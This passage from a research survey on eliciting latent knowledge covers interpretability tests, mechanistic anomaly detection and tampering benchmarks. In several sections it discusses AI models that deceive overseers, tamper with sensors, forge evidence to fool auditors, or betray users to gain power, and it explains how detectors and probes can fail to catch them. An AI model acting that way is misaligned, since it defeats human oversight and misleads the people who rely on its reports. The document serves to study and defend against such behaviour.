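Sutter and colleagues could not learn every alignment they tried. On a version of the task with two pairs, they tested an algorithm whose only intermediate step copied the first input, and the alignment's accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. When they cut the map's training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, accuracy on those 1,000 examples rose above 99%. This suggests that the map could memorize a solution but had too little capacity to learn a general one.

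Sutter and colleagues also ran one test on a shifted distribution, using names the map had never seen. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but the names could be familiar. With unseen names, they could no longer find an alignment for the random network, even with a complicated nonlinear map. For the fully trained network, the nonlinear map was still perfect and a linear one did reasonably well. The test therefore revealed that the random network's map had learned the task by itself. But it compared one explanation across two networks, whereas the vault requires comparing two explanations of one network.

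Another experiment is more like the vault example. Sutter and colleagues trained networks on a task that two different algorithms solve, with the same output for every input. They used interventions during training to make the network follow a chosen algorithm, so they knew which explanation was right. When they chose the first algorithm, linear maps gave perfect accuracy for it and about 75% for the second. When they chose the second, linear maps gave perfect accuracy for it and about 65% for the first. With nonlinear maps, the two algorithms were nearly impossible to tell apart in either case. The test inputs came from the same distribution as before, so the algorithms differed only under intervention.

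This supports the main hope behind the third view, that interventions can separate explanations with identical outputs. But they can do so only with the right class of maps, and the experiment favored linear maps by planting the algorithm's variables in particular units.

### Restricting the alignment map

The obvious reply to the theorem is to allow only simple maps. Researchers usually choose rotations or other linear functions because they hypothesize that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of internal states. A linear map can't recover an input from a complicated code and then run an algorithm on it, so the network must do more of the computation.

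The Pythia results give this some support. The largest model began to learn the name task after about 3,000 training steps. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance, whereas the most flexible map was nearly perfectly accurate at every stage, including before training. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify concluding that the linear map was detecting the real mechanism, though they find that conclusion tempting.

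Some concepts are also not linear. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix. Developers could allow slightly more complicated maps and penalize complexity, but nobody has a principled way to set the limit. Researchers faced the same difficulty with probes, the small classifiers that read a property from a network's states, and never resolved it.

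Even linear alignment maps can mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a unit to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. No later part of the model reads this unit, so the model's behavior doesn't change. A different direction in the model determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can use a direction halfway between this one and the gender unit's. Swapping values along that halfway direction carries gender information into the part of the state that controls the verb, so the model seems to use gender to choose between "is" and "are".

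The researchers call such a combination a parasite feature. One of its directions distinguishes inputs, and another, unrelated direction steers outputs. Using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, they found parasite features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient.

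A similar combination could hide a human simulator in the vault. Let *d* be 1 if the diamond is there and −1 if it is gone, and let *b* be 1 if a viewer would believe it is there and −1 if not. The forecast for the wiped lens depends only on whether *d* is positive. In ordinary scenes, *b* = *d*. Now suppose the alignment map finds the direction

*u* = 0.87*b* + 0.5*d*

which consists mostly of the viewer's belief. (The weights make *u* a direction of length 1, up to rounding.) In ordinary scenes, *u* is 1.37 when the diamond is there and −1.37 when it is gone. Swapping the first value into a scene where the diamond is gone adds 2.73 along this direction, which raises *d* by half of that, from −1 to 0.37. Since *d* is now positive, the forecast changes to show a diamond. The opposite swap works equally well, so *u* has perfect interchange intervention accuracy on ordinary scenes.

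Then a thief takes the diamond and leaves a good replica. A viewer would be fooled, so *b* = 1 and *d* = −1, and *u* = 0.87 − 0.5 = 0.37. A reporter that reads *u* answers that the diamond is there. This reporter is a simple linear map that passed every test on ordinary scenes, but here it gives the human simulator's answer. Changing *b* alone would expose the mistake, because the forecast wouldn't change, but the developers would first have to know which direction *b* was.

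In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share a mechanism without fitting an algorithm to describe it. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behavior, then check whether the internal states of one network's variants resemble each other more than they resemble those of the other network's variants.

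They tried this on networks that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, but the test still told the six solutions apart. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other, while sorting compared with counting scored 0.01.

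Developers could perhaps deliberately build several human simulators and compare a trained reporter with them. A close match would be a good reason to reject the reporter, but a poor match would show less, because training could produce a human simulator that works differently from all of theirs.

### Predictions under controlled shifts

Researchers also have reason to trust an explanation if it predicts what the network will do in conditions unlike those in which they found it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should test explanations under shifts that preserve the supposed mechanism but break competing shortcuts. They describe earlier work in which units and directions in BERT, a language model, seemed to encode simple concepts largely because researchers had inspected them using narrow datasets.

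Statistical guarantees don't remove the need for such tests. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove bounds on how far the measured match between a unit and a concept can differ from the true match. If researchers use accuracy to measure the match and compare a unit with 1,000 concepts on 10,000 images, the margin is about 2.3 percentage points for all 1,000 at once, with 95% confidence. But the images must be independent samples from one distribution, and the bound applies only to the match on that distribution. If "diamond" and "looks like a diamond" always coincide there, both can match the unit perfectly. Yan and colleagues give the example of a unit in a chest X-ray model that is thought to detect cloudy lungs but responds to a hospital's markings.

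Abstractions have a similar limit. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) points out that exact abstractions assume a fixed environment, even though how well an abstraction generalizes depends on the environment in which researchers learn it.

In the vault, controlled shifts have an advantage over more labels because developers don't need to know where the diamond is to check whether an explanation predicts the predictor's forecasts. If they think a certain direction stands for the diamond, they can reverse it in scenes with fake screens, bright lights or a second camera, and see whether the forecasts change as they would if the diamond had appeared or vanished. They could also copy values from scenes with replicas. In the example above, copying *u* from a replica scene into one where the diamond is visibly gone raises *d* only from −1 to −0.13. The explanation fails because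 the forecast still shows no diamond, although *u* is now positive.

This still depends on the developers' imagination. If they never think of a kind of tampering, they won't choose a shift that breaks the shortcut, and the explanation can pass every test they devise. Random interventions would cover more states, but many of those states wouldn't correspond to any possible scene, and nobody would know what the forecast should be.

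It also helps to run each method on a network with random weights, which can't contain the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to pictures of people in social situations. Several methods for explaining networks, including causal ones, likewise produce plausible results on random weights. The paper argues for testing each finding against explicit alternatives. For the vault, a random network is too easy to rule out, because the predictor does contain relevant structure. The important alternative is that the supposed diamond variable actually represents a viewer's belief.

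### The record of training

The approaches described so far study the predictor only after training. Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should also study how it developed, since the final weights may not be enough to explain why a structure is there.

Their clearest cautionary example is units that respond to only one class of image. These units once seemed a promising way to understand networks because each appeared to have an obvious meaning. Later work found that they harmed performance, and then that they were left over from early training. Someone who looked only at the finished network could easily have mistaken them for its main mechanism.

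Induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, are a more successful case. They form abruptly early in training, as the model gets better at learning from examples in its prompt. That timing is only a correlation, and later studies found that the link is less simple, since models rely on these heads less once they have memorized a task. In another case, researchers changed when a model developed an internal representation of grammar and confirmed that its grammatical abilities depended on that representation.

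Developers could do something similar with the vault by saving copies of the predictor during training and looking for a direction that appears when its forecasts of thefts improve. They could then train a second predictor that sees thefts later, and check whether the direction also appears later. If a direction appeared when the predictor learned to forecast how people react to footage, that would suggest it stood for a belief. Repeating the training could cost too much for a large predictor, and a smaller one might develop differently. Biderman and colleagues report that broad mechanisms are often consistent across training and model size, though the particular units involved vary, and that in some settings the mechanisms vary too.

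The evidence is also indirect. It helps explain how a structure arose, but a direction that first tracked the diamond could later track something else. And if most training scenes teach the predictor about diamonds and beliefs together, the directions for both may appear at about the same time.

### When the predictor represents what people believe

If a human simulator makes its own inferences from the footage, changing *d* while holding the footage fixed won't affect its answer. But the predictor may already represent what people believe. If guards appear in the footage, it has to forecast what they will do, and a guard who thinks the diamond is missing will sound the alarm. In that case, *b* is a real part of the predictor's mechanism, not an inert unit or an artifact of the alignment map.

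This makes the choice harder for every method in this section. A linear map may find *b* as easily as *d*, or a mixture of the two. The record of training may show that both developed for good reasons. An algorithm with a variable for the guard's belief could pass even a strict test, because it would correctly explain part of the network, but it would be a mistake to treat that variable as the answer to a question about the diamond.

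Interventions can still separate *b* from *d* if the two have different effects. Changing *b* should send the guard to the alarm without affecting what the camera shows after someone wipes the lens. Changing *d* should affect what the camera shows after the wipe, even if the guard's belief stays fixed. Developers therefore need effects of the diamond's location that don't depend on anyone's beliefs. The best candidates are physical effects, such as the weight on the pedestal or the path of a beam of light.

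In ordinary thefts, many forecasts depend on the diamond's location, so intervening on *d* provides evidence that labels and priors don't. The hardest case is tampering that replaces everything the sensors record with a simulation. The diamond's location then doesn't affect any later footage, so changing *d* changes no forecast, and the predictor may not even compute the location. Developers can still read the direction that represented the diamond in other scenes, but no intervention on this scene can confirm that it still does.

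## Fourth view: flag inputs on which acceptable explanations disagree

Developers may not have to choose one explanation. They could keep every explanation that passes their tests, and distrust any input on which at least one of them fails to account for the predictor's behavior. The owner of the vault would then learn that something about a plan is abnormal without learning which explanation is right.

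Flagging every disagreement can lead the owner to reject harmless plans. In the two-bit predictor example, the four rules that fit the training answers split two against two both when there is a theft and when the camera merely fails, so the owner would reject a plan that is harmless. With any predictor, if the owner kept every function that fit the training data, those functions could give any answer on a new state, and the owner would have to reject everything new. The approach therefore needs a narrower standard for which explanations to keep.

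### Trusting the reporter that raises the alarm

The varied set of reporters that Christiano and colleagues recommend as a stopgap could work roughly this way. Developers would vary the penalties and architectures as well as the data, and reject a plan if any reporter flags tampering.

A majority vote would be less safe because the reporters' mistakes probably have a common cause. A reporter that does well in training but fails on new scenes is most likely some kind of human simulator. If nine reporters output that the diamond is safe and one outputs that someone has hacked the camera, the nine may all be simulating the same fooled viewer. The tenth can't be simulating that viewer, because a fooled viewer wouldn't mention a hack.

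This reasoning fails if training has rewarded any reporter for alarming answers, or just for differing from the others. Ordinary errors also add up. If ten reporters each independently raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless plans, the owner will reject about 9.6% of harmless plans.

### Why a reporter's answers fit together

The approach that most excited Christiano and colleagues in 2021 was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to be there after 11, and the translator and the simulator both usually give answers that fit this. The translator's answers fit because it exposes some structure inside the predictor that keeps the diamond in place, while the simulator's fit because it searches for a story that a person would find coherent.

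One tentative definition of a "reason" is a way to verify that the answers will probably be consistent. The crudest way is to run the predictor and the reporter on many scenes and check whether the answers are consistent. But if one neuron represents the diamond at 10 minutes, another represents it at 11, and a large weight connects them, that weight is a much shorter reason.

Developers might then favor reporters with simpler reasons, or reporters whose consistency comes from the predictor rather than from their own computation. They could also treat the reason as evidence that the predictor and people are describing the same world and that the reporter correctly matches the two descriptions. Suppose a correct reporter is a million times as likely as a random one to produce a particular reason, and the prior odds that the reporter is correct are 1 to 100,000. Finding that reason would raise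 those odds to 10 to 1. A simulator's consistency would provide almost no such evidence, because a search for coherent stories will find them whether or not the reporter matches anything in the predictor.

Over the next year, the Center came to focus almost entirely on this approach and shifted its attention from the reporter's answers to the predictor's forecasts.

### The normal reason for a forecast

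Christiano described the new version in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* in November 2022. Developers begin with a set of scenes in which the diamond looks safe because it is safe. The predictor's forecasts for these scenes have a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels form a diamond, several cameras show it from consistent angles, and it stays the same from frame to frame.

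Something in the weights must produce this pattern. A simple predictor might have a variable for the diamond that rarely changes, while a more complicated one might track light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. Developers would use a computer to search for an explanation of the pattern, and nobody would need to be able to understand the explanation it found. For each new scene where the diamond looks safe, they would check whether that explanation still applies.

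Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames of video. The image normally stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable atoms, but now the atoms have changed, and it stays the same only because the thief built something that reflects light in the same way. The normal explanation would fail even if the replica were perfect down to the last atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas here an enormous disturbance happened to leave everything as it was. Christiano suggests that it may be fair to define an action as not stealing the diamond if it leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason.

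Mechanistic anomaly detection flags inputs that the network processes in an unusual way, whereas ordinary anomaly detection flags inputs that are themselves unusual. The network may process a strangely lit scene through its usual mechanism and an ordinary-looking scene through a new one. Let *f(x)* measure how safe the diamond looks in the forecast for input *x*, and let *E[f]* be the average of *f* over the training distribution *D*. For a new input *x\**, developers want to know how much of the difference *f(x\*) − E[f]* comes from the mechanisms that make *f* vary on *D*.

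### The procedure and the choice of ε

A real predictor probably has many mechanisms that can make the diamond look safe. Tampering may be one of them even if the training scenes contain no tampering, because the predictor can still give it a small probability. The explanation will then include a part that covers tampering, and developers may be unable to identify that part. Christiano's procedure only requires them to know roughly how large it could be.

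In the simplest case, *N* separate mechanisms make the diamond look safe, with probabilities *p₁*, *p₂*, …, *p_N*. Developers then take these steps:

1. Explain the pattern on *D*, which gives the list of mechanisms and their probabilities.
2. Choose a number *ε* that is larger than the share of the pattern that bad mechanisms could produce.
3. Call a set *S* of mechanisms "plausibly good" if it covers at least 1 − *ε* of the pattern, so that the probabilities in *S* add up to at least (1 − *ε*)(*p₁* + … + *p_N*).
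4. For a new input, find how much of the forecast each plausibly good set explains, and use the smallest amount as the input's score.

The set of all good mechanisms is plausibly good, because the bad ones produce less than *ε* of the pattern. So if every plausibly good set explains a forecast, the good mechanisms explain it too. A low score is weaker evidence, since it shows only that some plausibly good set does not explain the forecast.

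Suppose the diamond looks safe because nobody comes near it (probability 0.6), a lock stops the thief (0.3), an alarm scares the thief away (0.0999), or someone tampers with the camera (0.0001). The probabilities add up to 1. The table gives the score of a new scene in which one mechanism is entirely responsible:

| Mechanism | Probability on *D* | Score at *ε* = 0.00005 | Score at *ε* = 0.001 | Score at *ε* = 0.1 |
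|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes near | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lock | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alarm | 0.0999 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 0.0001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At *ε* = 0.001, a plausibly good set must cover at least 0.999. It can leave out tampering, since the rest cover 0.9999, but not the alarm, since that would reduce the total to 0.9001. So only scenes that depend on tampering get a score of 0. At *ε* = 0.1, a set needs to cover only 0.9, so it can leave out the alarm as well, and the procedure flags a harmless scene. At *ε* = 0.00005, which is below the true probability of tampering, no set can leave anything out, so the procedure fails to flag the tampering.

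A suitable *ε* must therefore be at least as large as the combined probability of all the bad mechanisms but smaller than the probability of the rarest good one, and there may be no such number. Christiano gives the example of a pattern with a billion equally common causes, such as a billion kinds of object permanence, and an *ε* of one in a billion. A plausibly good set can then leave out any one cause, so the procedure would flag an ordinary scene that depended on that cause alone. He considers such false alarms mild and manageable. Developers could make *ε* smaller, if their training data was clean enough to justify it, or have the AI propose plans that keep the diamond safe for the usual mixture of reasons.

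If a mechanism never contributed to the pattern on *D*, the explanation won't include it, so no set can cover it and the scene gets a score of 0 whatever *ε* is. This makes the procedure good at catching new kinds of theft but also causes most of the procedure's problems.

### What a sub-explanation may leave out

Real mechanisms overlap and interact, so Christiano replaces the sets with "sub-explanations", which keep some parts of the full explanation and ignore others. He warns that choosing a sub-explanation has to be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can arbitrarily label individual scenes good or bad.

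A classifier of that kind could accept every training scene and reject only the new one. It would cover all of the pattern on *D* and none of the new forecast, so every new scene would score 0. (Christiano describes the danger as finding a plausibly good reason that does explain any given scene, but the procedure takes the minimum, so the harmful choice is a reason that doesn't.) But a sub-explanation that left out the whole lock mechanism to reject one new scene would also fail to cover the 30% of training scenes that depend on the lock.

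The Center hopes heuristic arguments will provide explanations with the right structure. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by assuming that things are unrelated until someone points out a connection. Suppose a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond each give a normal reading in 90% of scenes. If the readings were unrelated, both would be normal in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of scenes. But each is normal exactly when the diamond is there, so both are normal in 90%. A better argument adds a term for this common cause. The term is the covariance of the two readings, which measures how much they vary together. Here it equals the variance of the diamond's presence, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which accounts for the missing 9 percentage points.

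Developers could keep or drop such a term as a unit. For a neural network, they would use the weights to work out how one layer's activations make the next layer's activations vary together. Unlike a proof, the argument could be wrong, but someone could correct it by adding terms. Christiano said in 2022 that the Center did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation. He also thought finding explanations might be impossible even with a good definition.

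### Whether the normal reason could cover a theft

Ramana Kumar pointed out in the comments that the procedure would fail if the explanation that worked in training also covered a theft. The predictor's version of object permanence might be about a group of circuits that happen to behave as if they tracked objects in the training scenes, rather than about objects themselves. Those circuits could go on predicting a steady diamond after someone had stolen it.

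Christiano (2022), replying under *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, pointed out that the procedure considers every plausibly good sub-explanation. It still works if one of them covers both the training scenes and the theft, as long as another covers only the training scenes. He was willing to assume that the predictor's concepts were as strange as possible, but he couldn't construct a case like Kumar's and asked for a concrete one. Kumar later objected that the approach might be unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that has the information that the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation still applies, and Kumar thought these conditions contradicted each other.

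Vikrant Varma asked about a model that is deceptive throughout training. Such a model might consider whether to tell the truth on every input, so its deceptive reasoning would be part of the normal explanation. Christiano replied that in training the model always decides to tell the truth. A sub-explanation can therefore replace the decision with the constant "tell the truth" and still account for all the model's training behavior. If the model later lies, this sub-explanation won't account for the lie, and the procedure will flag the input.

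Charlie Steiner worried that a detector would be a second AI, which might need a third to check it. In Christiano's view, the detector mainly searches for an explanation, and then for a part of it that covers the training data but not the new input. A computer can check the solutions to both problems, so nobody has to trust whatever found them. This assumes that a search can distinguish one mechanism from another in reasonable time, as people can distinguish primes from the rare non-primes that pass a simple test for primes.

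### A clever defense is also new

The most serious difficulty is that the detector may work too well, as Christiano puts it, because good plans can also succeed in new ways. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in any of the training scenes, and the AI later stops a thief with an ingenious defense. The diamond is safe for a different reason than in training, so the detector may flag the defense just as it would flag tampering.

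The commenter Vaniver thought this would be the typical case, because people want AI to do things nobody has done before. A new cancer drug can't cure patients for the normal reason if there was no cure before. Christiano answered that the patient only has to appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that the patient is healthy. The reason the patient remains healthy can be new. The difficulty is making the detector check only the link between the patient's health and what the camera shows.

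With one sensor, the Alignment Research Center sees no way to do this, because nothing marks where in the chain of causes the diamond's safety comes. A second sensor could mark it. Whether the AI stops a thief or there is no thief, the diamond's safety makes both the camera and the pressure plate look normal, and it is the last cause the two readings share. If a thief tampers with both sensors, they look normal without a safe diamond anywhere in the chain.

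The pattern to explain is now that both sensors look normal together. As before, developers look for the plausibly good sub-explanation that accounts for as little of this pattern as possible on the new input. But they now also require the sub-explanation to account for each sensor's reading separately on that input.

With the ingenious defense, a sub-explanation must include the link from the defense to the diamond's being safe in order to account for the camera's reading. It must also include the term by which a safe diamond makes the readings agree, since almost all of the agreement in training came from that term. The link and the term together account for the agreement on the new input, so the detector doesn't flag the plan.

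With tampering, the sub-explanation has to link the thief to the camera's reading and, separately, to the plate's. But it can leave out the term by which tampering makes the two readings agree, because that term contributed almost nothing in training. It then accounts for each reading but leaves their agreement looking like a coincidence, so the detector flags the plan.

This can work only if the diamond sometimes visibly goes missing in training, because otherwise the readings would never vary and there would be no covariance to explain. Christiano thought the method looked plausible for simple heuristic arguments, but the Center had mostly put it aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

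He also gave reasons to continue even if the difficulty remained. An AI can still do things no person understands as long as the diamond appears on camera through the same mechanism. If the aim is to catch a model that has started to deceive people, flagging every unfamiliar situation for people to investigate may be enough. That would help less if the situation required an immediate decision, or if people couldn't judge it even after a warning.

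### Matolcsi's criticisms

David Matolcsi worked on this research at the Center from October 2023 to January 2025 and published a series of criticisms after leaving. He mainly objected that nobody had a working algorithm or knew what one would look like, which made it hard even to predict how often the detector would raise false alarms. He expected a false alarm whenever a thief used a slightly different drill, while his colleagues expected them only in stranger situations. He also doubted that any rule would count it as normal for the AI to shoot down thieves' nanobot swarms with its own nanobots, while still counting tampering as abnormal.

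The Center answered that tampering is fragile. If an AI tampers with two cameras and someone removes half of its actions, one camera may show the diamond while the other shows an empty pedestal. If someone removes half of an honest defense, the thief might escape with the diamond, but the two cameras would still agree. Developers could therefore remove various parts of a plan, use the predictor to generate the new footage, and reject the plan if the cameras ever disagreed.

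Matolcsi thought this was clever but found several problems with it. A plan with *n* actions has 2ⁿ subsets, or over a million for 20 actions, though he thought an efficient search could probably handle this. A more serious problem is that an AI could hire people to do the tampering. If the order to hire them were removed, neither camera would be tampered with, so the two would still agree. In such cases, the Center hoped to remove parts of the explanation instead of actions. But an honest defense also depends on facts such as the constancy of gravity, and Matolcsi had no idea whether the footage would still make sense without them.

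The test can also reject an honest plan. Suppose the thief is trying to hack both cameras and the AI protects them. With half of its actions removed, the AI protects only one camera, so the thief hacks the other and the two disagree. The Center acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

For deceptive models, Matolcsi questioned whether a betrayal would count as abnormal. A model that behaves well only to gain power later, and then betrays its users to gain power, in a sense has the same reason for both. Christiano's reply to Varma shows how a detector could still separate good behavior from betrayal, by treating the decision to behave well as a constant. Matolcsi argued that nobody had shown why the line between normal and abnormal would fall between them without also causing many false alarms.

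The Center often studied an easier problem in which it is clear what counts as an anomaly. Developers have a slow model they trust and a fast one they don't, and they want to detect when the fast model does something the slow one wouldn't have done, without running the slow one. Matolcsi doubted that even this was feasible. A slow chess program might search through every possible continuation, while a fast neural network picks a move almost at once. They may often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine matching the network's activations to steps in the search.

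He thought the plan was most likely to fail because of what he called empirical regularities. A language model given "Barack" predicts "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training text, and nothing inside the network explains why they did. An explanation of the model has to accept this as a brute fact. But it must not accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, since the good behavior could be deceptive. It also should not explain more than the model has learned. If a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both, a search for the best explanation might use its whole budget rediscovering gravity.

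One defense of the plan is that training by gradient descent already determines which facts a model memorizes and which it derives, so a search for explanations could divide them the same way. Matolcsi replied that the search is harder, because it must explain deception even when that doesn't improve the model's predictions. A researcher at the Center first answered that a formal theory of heuristic arguments would be valuable even if these uses for it failed. After further discussion, the researcher agreed that no realistic application could avoid the problem of empirical regularities, and thought the Center should work on it alongside the formal theory.

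### Estimating behavior from the weights

Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center has concentrated on a goal that is easier to test. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes using a network's weights to learn more about its outputs than is possible by running it on random inputs with the same amount of compute. The Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by Mike Winer, calls estimates made this way mechanistic. They never rely on the assumption that unexamined behavior resembles examined behavior, whether in the whole network or in any part of it.

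An example from number theory shows the difference. Give each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 600 scores of +1 and 400 of −1. Sampling estimates the average as 200/1,000 = 0.2, on the assumption that the unchecked numbers are like the checked ones. A mechanistic estimate might start by assuming that the two scores are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next. The 1,000 results then provide no information about the other numbers, and the estimate is 200/2³⁰, or about 0.0000002. If that assumption is wrong, the Center expects a structural reason, which someone could add to the estimate.

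Wu, Lecomte and colleagues did this for simple layered networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Their method tracks the averages, covariances and higher-order statistics of the activations from one layer to the next, without running the network. With 256 units per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient for networks with four. For networks with eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

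The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events, which matters for a vault where tampering almost never occurs. In one test, it used about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 random inputs. For events 100 times rarer than one in 5,695, its typical error was under 30%. A random sample of 5,695 inputs would have about a 99% chance of containing no such event, in which case the estimated probability would be zero.

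Random networks haven't learned anything, so they contain no diamond to look for. Wu and colleagues expect that estimates for trained networks will probably require the record of training. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, from random networks to trained ones, to be much harder.

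The plan for that step is to follow training as it happens and add each new structure to the estimate when it appears in the weights. Waiting until training is over could be too late. According to the Alignment Research Center, most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do, and a finished network could in principle be that opaque. Adding each fact to the estimate as the model learns it also lets the estimate include facts that no person knows, such as the one about transistors that even the best human labelers lacked. Winer admits that the Center doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of this step.

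The plan also partly addresses Matolcsi's worry about brute facts. Developers would require mechanistic analysis only for the model. They would learn about the world from samples, because the world hasn't been trained to deceive them. The Center had spent little time on the details by June 2026.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of the program. Winer writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he can't begin to say how it would work, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete; Matolcsi put the chance near zero. Christiano thinks it very likely that every computation has a good explanation, but sees less than a 50% chance that finding one is not much harder than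 training the network.

An accurate estimate of what the sensors will show still wouldn't reveal whether the diamond is there. In the comments on his 2026 post, Christiano suggests asking what an investigation would find, without having to carry it out. The owner could ask for the probability that a jeweler sent into the vault would find a fake. That probability should rise sharply when a plan involves a replica, but not if the plan would fool the jeweler too. For those cases, he says, developers still have to work out how to refer to the causes of what people observe, and not just to the observations. The Center hasn't spent much time on this recently, because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all.

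## What trained readouts and detectors do on new inputs: the experiments

To test whether a trained reporter acts as a direct translator, researchers need a network whose knowledge they can check, training inputs on which the competing explanations agree, and new inputs on which those explanations differ. They rarely find all three together, so they usually build them, most often by training a language model to make a particular mistake.

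Most of these experiments report a number called AUROC. A probe or detector gives every input a score, and the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a true statement, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A result well below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score negative cases higher than positive ones on the test inputs.

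### Language models with a quirk

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned (trained further) eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes/no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model gives the correct answer, if it can, when the prompt mentions Alice, and follows a faulty rule when the prompt mentions Bob. Under Bob's rule for addition, a sum is correct only if its first digit is one too high, so the model rejects 34 + 25 = 69 for Alice and accepts it for Bob. Under his rule for geography, a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

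The researchers then trained linear probes on the models' internal states for Alice's questions, with the correct answers as labels. Such a probe could learn to read either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, since these match whenever the prompt mentions Alice. The two answers differ on Bob's questions.

In the hardest test, the probes learned from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and had to judge the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79. For comparison, a probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53 on the same questions, and one that had learned the correct answers scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best method therefore recovered about three quarters of the gap:

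(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

(The paper gives 75%, from unrounded figures.) Without the jump in difficulty, it recovered 89%. The average covers results from 92% on hemispheres to 40% on science questions. Still, this is some support for the hope that the easiest thing for a reporter to learn is to read off what the network has already computed.

Probes on the middle and later layers did well on Alice's questions. On Bob's, probes on the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth, while some on the later layers switched to tracking the model's output. Mallen and colleagues recommend the earliest layer whose probe does nearly as well as the best one on questions like those in training. A developer can follow that rule without labels for Bob's questions. But the researchers arrived at it partly by seeing which layers worked on those questions, and the owner of the vault has no answers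 to check against.

They also tried preferring consistency, much as the second view proposes. A method called contrast-consistent search looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to 1. It needs labels only to decide which end of the direction means "true". Its probes rarely switched to the model's output, but they were less accurate and recovered only 54% of the gap. The method is attractive mainly because it can train on questions nobody can label, but when the researchers trained it on all the questions, including Bob's, its probes recovered only 15% of the gap.

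Small changes in prompt wording also affected the results. On Mistral 7B, the methods recovered an average of 63% of the gap with one fixed prompt format, but only 41% when the format varied at random. Contrast-consistent search fell from 67% to about zero. Ending every prompt with the same question about whether the statement was factually correct brought the average back up to 61%.

Bob is a much weaker rival than the human simulator, which fits every training label. He would get many of Alice's training questions wrong, so the labels already count against a probe that reads his answer, and the main remaining rival is the model's own next word. Fine-tuning may also have added the quirk on top of what the model knew from its original training, leaving an older representation of the truth for a probe to find. A predictor that learned about diamonds and viewers' beliefs at the same time might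 be harder to read.

### A vault written in Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets. One of them, made up of short programs about a vault, comes closer to the original story. The vault is a list that starts out holding a Diamond object. A protector and a robber each run a few lines of code, and then three measurements check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault.

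The protector's code may keep the diamond in the list, or it may tamper with the measurements. In one example, the protector replaces the function that measures shine with one that always returns the value for a diamond, and rewrites the vault's printed description. The robber then swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock. All three measurements still indicate a diamond, which makes the program a "fake positive".

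The trusted programs use only simple actions, and their measurements are always correct. The untrusted programs can include tampering. The training data has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 10% are fake positives and 40% are real positives. The researchers first train a model to predict the measurements on every program, including those with tampering, to serve as the predictor. They can then fit a probe to the trusted programs alone and test whether it ranks real positives above fake ones.

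The rival explanation here, "all three measurements will look right", closely resembles the human simulator. It fits every trusted label as well as "the diamond is in the list" does. The model certainly represents the measurements, because it has learned to predict them.

On the vault programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines, although the paper is inconsistent about whether they nearly matched a probe trained on the true labels. Results were worse on a dataset of stories GPT-4 wrote about AIs with a profit target. Some AIs plan to earn the money, while others plan to forge a bank's website and fool the auditor. Probes fitted to the trusted stories failed systematically on new ones. They scored significantly below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate faked profits as more genuine than real ones.

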